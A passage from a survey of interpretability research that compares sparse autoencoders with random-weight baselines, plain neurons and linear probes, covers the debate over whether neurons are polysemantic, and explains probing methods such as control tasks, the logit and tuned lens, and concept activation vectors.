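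Gorton presents these results as examples, not a systematic survey. To save compute, Gorton trained the SAEs for the two deepest layers on only one of each layer's parallel branches, assuming that a feature would stay within a branch. Later experiments showed that many features are spread across branches, so those SAEs must have missed some. The new curve detectors are still better supported than most features from language models, because Gorton also tested them on drawn curves, independently of the pictures that suggested the label.

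### SAEs on random transformers

Such a test is rarely possible on language models, so researchers usually judge SAE features with an automated interpretability score. One language model reads examples that activate a feature and describes what they share. A model then uses only this description to predict which other pieces of text activate the feature. A high score shows that the description fits, but not that the feature reflects anything learned by the model under study.

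In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomization test used on saliency maps to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained new SAEs on the resulting activations. In other versions, they kept the trained token embeddings or used each model's weights from before training. As a control, they used the trained model but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

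In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The control kept the trained weights but lacked meaningful embeddings. The random models were untrained but gave each token a consistent vector, which is apparently enough for a good score. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower. An earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues also found a clear difference, but in a one-layer transformer.

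A likely explanation is that text is sparse before any model processes it, since most words are absent from most sentences. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few directions, x = Σ aⱼfⱼ. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = Σ aⱼ(Wfⱼ),

which has the same few coefficients and new directions. An SAE can recover this structure from a random layer because the layer has only passed it on. Similarly, a bird's outline can show up in a saliency map for a random image classifier because the photograph supplied it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks may make their inputs sparser, and left open which effect matters more. Results from chess support the role of the data. A 2024 study found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones, and a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be sparse in the input.

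The features from trained and random models did differ in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A feature that responds only to "towels" has an entropy of zero. In random models, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. The SAEs had captured an effect of training that the standard score did not reflect.

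### SAEs that are partly random themselves

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model unchanged and randomized parts of the SAE. They first tested SAEs on synthetic activations whose true features they knew. These features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them. Each SAE had the ideal settings of 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones.

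When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs explained 71% of the variance in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none, though they still explained about 67% of the variance. A dictionary can evidently reconstruct activations well without containing the directions that produced them. The synthetic features were independent of one another, unlike those in real text, and the team expects real text to be harder.

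The team trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, with some parts of the SAEs fixed at random values. The table shows results for one design with about 160 features active at a time. "Probing" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature, where guessing gives 0.50. "Editing" measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

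| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version with its decoder kept close to random also scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they say that their baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline comes close to trained SAEs on all of them. Across their main experiments, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

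The baseline with the best interpretability score is also only partly random. Its decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, but a direction could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with something learned in training. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder was trained without this constraint, and the interpretability score measures only which text activates a feature, which the encoder determines. With the encoder fixed at random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. But the decoder's remaining ability to learn can't fully explain the baseline's results, because when the team raised the required similarity to 0.95, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

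The team also compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. In two of the four layers they examined, some trained features showed clearer concepts in their top images. Many trained features in the other two layers were ambiguous, and the trained SAEs did not always differ sharply from the random ones.

### What the random baselines rule out

Given these results, neither a high interpretability score nor good reconstruction is enough to show that an SAE has found features the model learned. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a hypothetical SAE that would do well on both measures. A small set of uninterpretable features, as many as the activation has dimensions, would do all the reconstruction, and every other feature would respond to one specific pair of words. For Gemma-2-2B, the uninterpretable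 features would be 2,304 out of 73,728, or about 3%, so the average interpretability would be excellent. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

The results do not show that SAEs fail to find learned features, as both teams acknowledge. Some of the evidence from changing features and observing the model also still stands. In the editing benchmark, a training procedure chooses which of the SAE's many features to change, which gives even random directions a good chance of success. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they had already labeled and grouped the features, so their success is harder to attribute to such a search.

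One reply, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), proposes instead to check whether the same features recur when researchers retrain the SAE from another random start. It confirms on GPT-2 that features from a random model can get high interpretability scores, but finds that they do not recur from one SAE to the next. Whether features recur may therefore distinguish trained models from random ones where the interpretability score does not.

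*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same data from different starting points learn different sets of features, which casts doubt on using them to explain particular features of a model. The paper's measurements of overall activations, such as how unusual they are for text with typos, hardly changed from one SAE to another. An SAE may therefore describe the overall arrangement of a model's activations reliably even if many of its individual features depend on chance.

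### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) places these findings in a wider pattern. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a huge number of small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% level, about 50 of every 1,000 tests will look significant by chance.

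The paper reproduces the effect with a randomly initialized BERT and 300 film-review sentences. Several directions in the random activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations, but it would not remove Heap and colleagues' result, because features from random transformers have clear themes, far beyond what chance would produce. The right baseline is therefore a random network rather than chance. The paper lists similar failures for saliency maps, probes, circuit discovery and other causal methods.

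As a remedy, the paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, reporting its uncertainty and testing it against a specific alternative. That alternative can be a model with random weights, but researchers can also randomize a single block of layers, rotate the activations or use a checkpoint from early in training. Each comparison helps answer a different question about where a result comes from.

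The paper treats passing such tests as a low bar because, even after a method passes them, several incompatible explanations often fit the same observations equally well, and more of the same data will not decide between them. For example, many different SAE dictionaries can reconstruct a set of activations about equally well. The paper recommends restricting which explanations are admissible. The sparsity penalty is one such restriction, but the synthetic tests and the differences between retrained SAEs suggest that it is too weak.

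### Comparisons with simpler methods

If researchers can't check SAE features against a list of true ones, they can still test whether the features are useful. Smith and colleagues tested this by using them to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The tests used new datasets and jailbreaks that did not appear in training. Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage on this new data because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

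Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect on the new data, with an AUROC above 0.999. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A detector using a single SAE feature could not fit the training set well. A detector using about 20 features could, but it did worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

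The team could not tell whether the SAEs were poor or "harmful intent" is not a combination of a few basic concepts. They gave SAE research lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool. A parallel study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that adding SAE probes to a set of standard probes brought no consistent improvement. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that early results repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

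*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on detecting 500 concepts in text and steering Gemma models towards them. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and a zero on any of these made the overall score zero. Difference in means, one of the simplest methods, subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it.

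| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Much of the SAEs' poor performance in detection came from their feature labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, its detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, though simple word counts did about as well. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. The linear probe was excellent at detection but even worse than SAEs at steering, so a direction that detects a concept does not necessarily control it. Integrated gradients scored only 0.426 for detection, below chance.

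In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark was unfair to SAEs. They relabelled features by matching them to the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. They discarded features that seemed unlikely to steer well and kept only the 50 best matches. These features steered nearly as well as the LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting. These results show that SAEs contain some good steering directions, but someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may not find one.

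Researchers using SAEs don't have to decide in advance what to look for, an advantage these benchmarks do not measure. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only their harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have told the two apart by punctuation alone. They fixed the data before training the final probes, so the linear probe benefited too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods could find similar faults.

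The original neurons may be a stronger baseline than researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do, and they use gradients to trace circuits directly through the neurons.

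## Reading single neurons

Researchers turned to sparse dictionaries largely because they believed single neurons were too tangled to interpret. Two examples from InceptionV1 did much to spread that belief. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped publish both, argued that he and his colleagues had misread them. The dispute that followed is mostly about how to decide what a neuron responds to, a problem researchers first tackled systematically on image classifiers.

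### Matching neurons to labelled pictures

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored neurons against a collection of pictures called Broden, in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, the method finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the pictures. It enlarges the neuron's activation map to the size of the picture and marks the area M above that level. It then compares M with the area L that people labelled with a given concept:

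IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|,

where IoU stands for intersection over union and the sums run over the pictures. The best-matching concept becomes the neuron's label if its score exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a neuron marks 200 pixels in total, people labelled 1,000 pixels as dog, and 150 pixels are in both areas. The score is 150/(200 + 1,000 − 150) = 0.14, so the neuron counts as a dog detector although it misses 85% of the dog pixels. The cut-off has to be low because the marked area is small. If a concept covers 2% of the pixels, a neuron that marks 0.5% of them can score at most 0.25. The examples on Bau and colleagues' project page, such as neurons for trains and houses, score between about 0.09 and 0.29.

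The team checked the labels with human raters, using only neurons that people had managed to describe. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones, because the method can only recognize concepts in its dataset, Broden, which has few labels for simple patterns.

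Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons match concepts better than other directions in a layer do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotation can be undone, so the rotated layer contains the same information, yet its channels matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Bolukbasi and colleagues got the opposite result on BERT, but they tested units from the residual stream.

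A neuron that is easy to interpret isn't necessarily important. DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from image classifiers and found that interpretable ones, such as "cat neurons", mattered no more than confusing ones.

### Descriptions written by a language model

Text has no equivalent of Broden, since nobody has labelled passages for everything a neuron might respond to. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model describe each neuron instead. To score each description, they had a model use it to guess the neuron's activation on each token of a text, then compared the guesses with the true values. Researchers later scored descriptions of SAE features in much the same way.

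The table shows an invented neuron that is most active just before a word for a boat, with guesses from two descriptions.

| Token | True activation | Guess from "boats" | Guess from "a boat comes next" |
|---|---|---|---|
| passengers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| boarded | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| the | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| boat | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Correlation with the truth | | −0.18 | 0.93 |

A low score can therefore mean that the description is bad, not that the neuron is a mixture. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have several unrelated functions, but was often detecting that "boat" would come next. The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

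Single neurons scored very poorly for interpretability in 2023. Cammarata reports that about 1.7% of the neurons in the OpenAI project counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. A human rater gave 0 out of 14 to the median neuron in the one-layer transformer on which Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

Descriptions of neurons have since improved. Choi and colleagues (2024) generated 20 descriptions of each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They kept the description that let a specially trained model predict the neuron's activations most accurately.

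### The two examples from InceptionV1

Neuron 4e:55, named for its position in the network, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these had something in common but rejected the idea, because images synthesized to activate the neuron showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle shared feature. Introductory texts repeated this conclusion as settled. *What are polysemantic neurons* explains that if the neuron detected a shared feature such as sleekness, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets, and reports that it responds only to cats and cars.

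In the other example, a car detector passes its signal to a set of neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect mainly dogs. Olah and colleagues concluded that the network was saving space by storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it. They called this superposition. They published no other circuit like it, and Cammarata says he never saw another.

### Cammarata's rereading

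Cammarata now thinks that 4e:55 detects V shapes. A Chinese trade-press account of his essay, Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), says that the neuron is excited by images including fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat, and suppressed by round objects such as balls and wheels. To find this, he adjusted the image synthesis so that its pictures activated the network along the same paths as real photographs, and he looked at what suppressed the neuron as well as what excited it. Without such a restriction, the synthesis tends to add whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron responds to them, because ImageNet contains many cats and dogs.

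If flames do excite the neuron, the new reading passes the kind of test that *What are polysemantic neurons* proposed for sleekness. That result would also contradict the same text's report that nothing else excites the neuron. Testing the neuron on drawings would be more decisive, as it was for the curve detectors. Cammarata is right if a bare V excites the neuron about as much as a cat's face does, but if the V excites it only weakly, the V shape is at most part of the answer. It is also unclear how a V shape would explain the neuron's response to cat legs.

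Cammarata's team traced gradients and removed connections in the car circuit. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, whether dogs or cars. Later layers use that information in separate circuits for cars and dogs, and no neuron recovers a hidden "car" from the combination.

Cammarata also trained new image models with the same size and training data as InceptionV1 but newer architectural improvements. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, but he reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer of the new models are easy to interpret. He attributes the difference to design problems in InceptionV1 that made its late layers overflow. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as a single one for many kinds of car, and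 larger ones had neurons for specific cars. None of the networks seemed to pack unrelated things into one neuron.

In a more extreme test described by Leiphone, he cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were interpretable but broader than before. One covered both curves and rings, and replaced the ten separate curve detectors. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it may appear. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, networks packed features together only when those features were rare, and curves and edges are among the most common things in photographs. Rare concepts in a late layer or in a language model would be a harder test.

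Gorton's SAEs are some evidence for the other side. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the SAEs split it into a separate feature for each orientation. But two kinds of curve are at least related, unlike a cat and a car, so Cammarata could count this neuron as a case of generalization.

### Recursive generalization and the audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata thinks neurons come to look tangled through what he calls "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something related, then from there to something else. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would call the neuron polysemantic.

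*Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's 2021 paper on CLIP, reports that one of the model's neurons responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and that forcing this neuron to be active makes CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

One objection to the theory is that a person can link almost any two things by a chain of associations, but records of training make it testable. If the theory is correct, each new response a neuron develops should be closely related to one it already has, whereas under superposition a neuron should pick up things that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related. Cammarata says that he has watched neurons grow over training and that the pattern expected under the theory holds wherever he has looked.

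Even a neuron whose history makes sense can be hard to use in circuit analysis. A large weight from the "iy" neuron could matter for spelling, home repairs or both, and the researcher has to find out which.

For language models, Cammarata counts "poles" instead of neurons. In most current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign is a pole. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single function.

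The rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress, because the models, tools, criteria and even units differ. Splitting each neuron into two poles by itself makes each unit more likely to have a single job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying too heavily on any one score.

### Testing descriptions by what they predict

Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, published a companion paper in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top and bottom 3% of its range.

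The team then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped its activations by the role they play. Most neurons had either a single role or one that far outweighed the rest. One neuron, for instance, responds mainly to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons by running experiments on them, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways:

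- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- The team removed the neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

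The 95% is the least impressive of these results because random text rarely mentions Colorado, so a search for the word would also do well. A harder comparison would use passages about Colorado that leave the neuron inactive. The replacement test is better than a correlation because it weights each error by its effect on the model. But it covers only strong activations, and people predicted image models much less accurately when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme examples. The writing test is strong evidence that the descriptions capture something that causes the activation. In *ContextBench*, GPT-4o rarely beat real text in this way for SAE features.

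Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied the outputs of neurons rather than the inputs that activate them. An MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so its output can be simple even if its inputs are varied. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for John the Gospel writer. Its automatic description doesn't mention John. Using the J-lens, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, a shared word isn't quite a shared concept, and some other part of the model has to distinguish the two Johns.

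In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons for practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues had already shown that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the MLP's output. By that point the layer has shrunk its expanded vector back to the size of the residual stream, so each entry is a mixture of neurons. When they used the neurons themselves, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. This is roughly what one would expect from Bau and colleagues' rotation test, since only the neurons have a nonlinear function applied to them one at a time.

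One experiment gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model has to choose between "have" and "has". Neurons were ranked by attribution, and all but the top ones were set to their average values. With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it. The advantage of SAEs had therefore come partly from the attribution method.

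They then repeated the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing any group except "state" changed the model's answer. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

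Choosing 23 of 257 neurons for their clear descriptions makes the circuit look easier to understand than it is. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Objections to the case for clean neurons

Several researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes their responses from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers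 had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Tigges and colleagues published their measurements three weeks later, which partly answers Potts's criticism. The measurements don't address Hilton's complaint about how much of the computation anyone can explain, since someone could label every neuron in a model correctly and still not know how the model writes a proof.

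testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on the texts used. The post asks for tests on nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, since safety researchers most need explanations when a model meets something unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues' unit 221, which seemed to mean something different in each dataset, shows why this matters.

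inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the sparsity result holds for other models. The study covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each, it measured how many neurons one must keep on every token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

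| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even in Goodfire's own model, the share of active neurons kept depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. A more efficient ranking needs 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens.

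These counts are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. A larger model may need more neurons because it makes finer distinctions. The counts are also consistent with the 200-neuron circuit of Arora and colleagues, which explains only the choice between a singular and a plural verb. But accounting for everything a model does on one token requires reading far more neurons in a large model, however clear their labels are.

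Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two sides, expecting superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model near its full capacity but not in its MLP neurons. The stream needs much more compression because every layer communicates through it. If the neurons were in superposition as well, interference would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also points to VPD, a method for dividing a model into smaller parts, which finds fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. The argument is partly theoretical, but it would explain how neurons can be readable while the stream between them is not. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition is only one explanation for the observation that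 neurons are polysemantic.

### If the vision finding was wrong

Researchers brought the idea of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, from InceptionV1 to language models along with their tools. If Cammarata is right, the idea came partly from a weakness in one of those tools, image synthesis, which kept producing dogs and cats. The idea then influenced which tools researchers built for language models. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still listed polysemantic neurons as the first obstacle to reading a model's weights.

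Correcting the two vision examples would not by itself show that language-model neurons are easy to interpret. Elhage and colleagues could rarely interpret them in 2021, and the low scores of 2023 came from text. That evidence also looks weaker now, because better descriptions make many neurons look simpler.

The case for training SAEs on MLP neurons would be much weaker, while the case for training them on the residual stream would be unchanged if Linsefors is right. Either way, developers of a new dictionary method should compare it with plain neurons, using the same attribution method for both. Arora and colleagues note that Ameisen and colleagues did not do this for their transcoders, which they compared only with neurons chosen by how active they were.

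The same caution applies to the new view, which also began with image models. The finding that 99% of the last-layer neurons in a retrained classifier are easy to interpret is not evidence about Qwen3-32B, so the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B has to be judged on evidence from that model.

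## Probes, concept directions and edits to weights

Researchers who read neurons or train sparse autoencoders collect features first and work out what they mean afterwards. Looking for a property chosen in advance, such as stripes or a dangerous request, is often simpler. A probe tests whether a layer's activations encode the property. Researchers can also represent the property as a direction in the activations and measure or change its effect on the output, or edit the weights so that the model responds differently from then on.

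### Linear classifiers on every layer

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, froze an image classifier and trained a separate linear classifier on the activations hₖ of each layer k:

pₖ = softmax(Wₖhₖ + bₖ)

Training adjusts only the probe's weights Wₖ and bias bₖ, so the probe has no effect on the network. Each probe chose from the same set of categories as the network. On ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer tested, decreasing at almost every step. No layer can contain more information about the image than the pixels do, but the later layers rearrange that information so that a linear classifier can use it.

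Probes also helped diagnose a fault. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a connection that skipped the first half of the layers. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the skipped layers.

A probe can score well even when the network has learned nothing. On handwritten digits, the untrained layers of a small network reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. As with saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, random weights can preserve or even expose structure already in the input.

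Barez and colleagues list probing studies on text from 2015, a year before Alain and Bengio's paper, so probes did not simply move from vision to language. Those studies usually looked for properties that the model had never been trained to output, such as a word's part of speech. This makes a high score harder to interpret, because the probe may have learned the task by itself.

### Control tasks

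A probe can be trained to label each word as a noun, a verb or something else, using a language model's activations. The activations identify the word, so the probe could memorize that "dog" is a noun without using any grammatical information in them. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it as a control task. The model can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorize them. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table shows the results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model older than BERT.

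| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were equally accurate on the grammar task, but the large MLP was almost as accurate when the labels were random. On another task, identifying the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP did slightly better on the random version than on the real one. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second.

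*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is simply to memorize each word's tag. A control task therefore measures one particular shortcut, and researchers have to choose the task to suit the problem.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls to test probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen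 2.5 7B.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A language model already contains a classifier that can serve as a probe, the final matrix W_U that turns the residual stream into token scores. *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, applied it to the middle layers of GPT-2. The final stream is the stream at layer ℓ plus everything that later layers add. The logit lens leaves out those additions:

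LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U

A softmax then gives a probability for each token. When the text so far ended in "an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" at earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" at later ones. In general, it showed rough predictions that gradually improved over the layers.

The post presents the lens as an original observation and does not mention Alain and Bengio. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues built on both the post and Alain and Bengio's work in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), after finding that the logit lens often failed on models other than GPT-2. On GPT-2, the middle layers had almost never resembled the input, but on BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top guess was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. The lens was also biased on GPT-Neo, where it consistently favoured some tokens more than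 the model's final output did.

The tuned lens adds a learned matrix and a learned constant for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓh_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The constant b_ℓ compensates for what later layers add on average. If they raise the score of "the" by 3 in every text, the logit lens's score for "the" is always 3 too low, and b_ℓ can correct this. The matrix A_ℓ allows for layers that represent the same thing in different directions. Training makes the lens's probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible.

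Alain and Bengio trained their probes on the correct labels. The tuned lens is trained on the model's own output instead, so it isn't rewarded for learning facts that the model hasn't learned. It also keeps W_U rather than learning a new classifier for every layer. For the largest GPT-2, with a stream of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the lens learns a matrix of 2.6 million entries per layer instead of 80 million.

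The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens on every model tested. When Belrose and colleagues removed the directions that most affected the lens, the model's output also tended to change disproportionately. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, about as well as one trained on Vicuna. But training rewards the lens for showing the final answer as early as possible, so it is likely to miss unstated intermediate steps, such as "spider" in the question about legs. The Jacobian lens, which uses an average gradient in place of A_ℓ, was designed to find such steps.

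### Concept activation vectors

A probe can show that a layer contains information about stripes, but not whether the network uses it to recognize zebras. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, combined probes with gradients to find out. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), works as follows:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and record a layer's activations for both.
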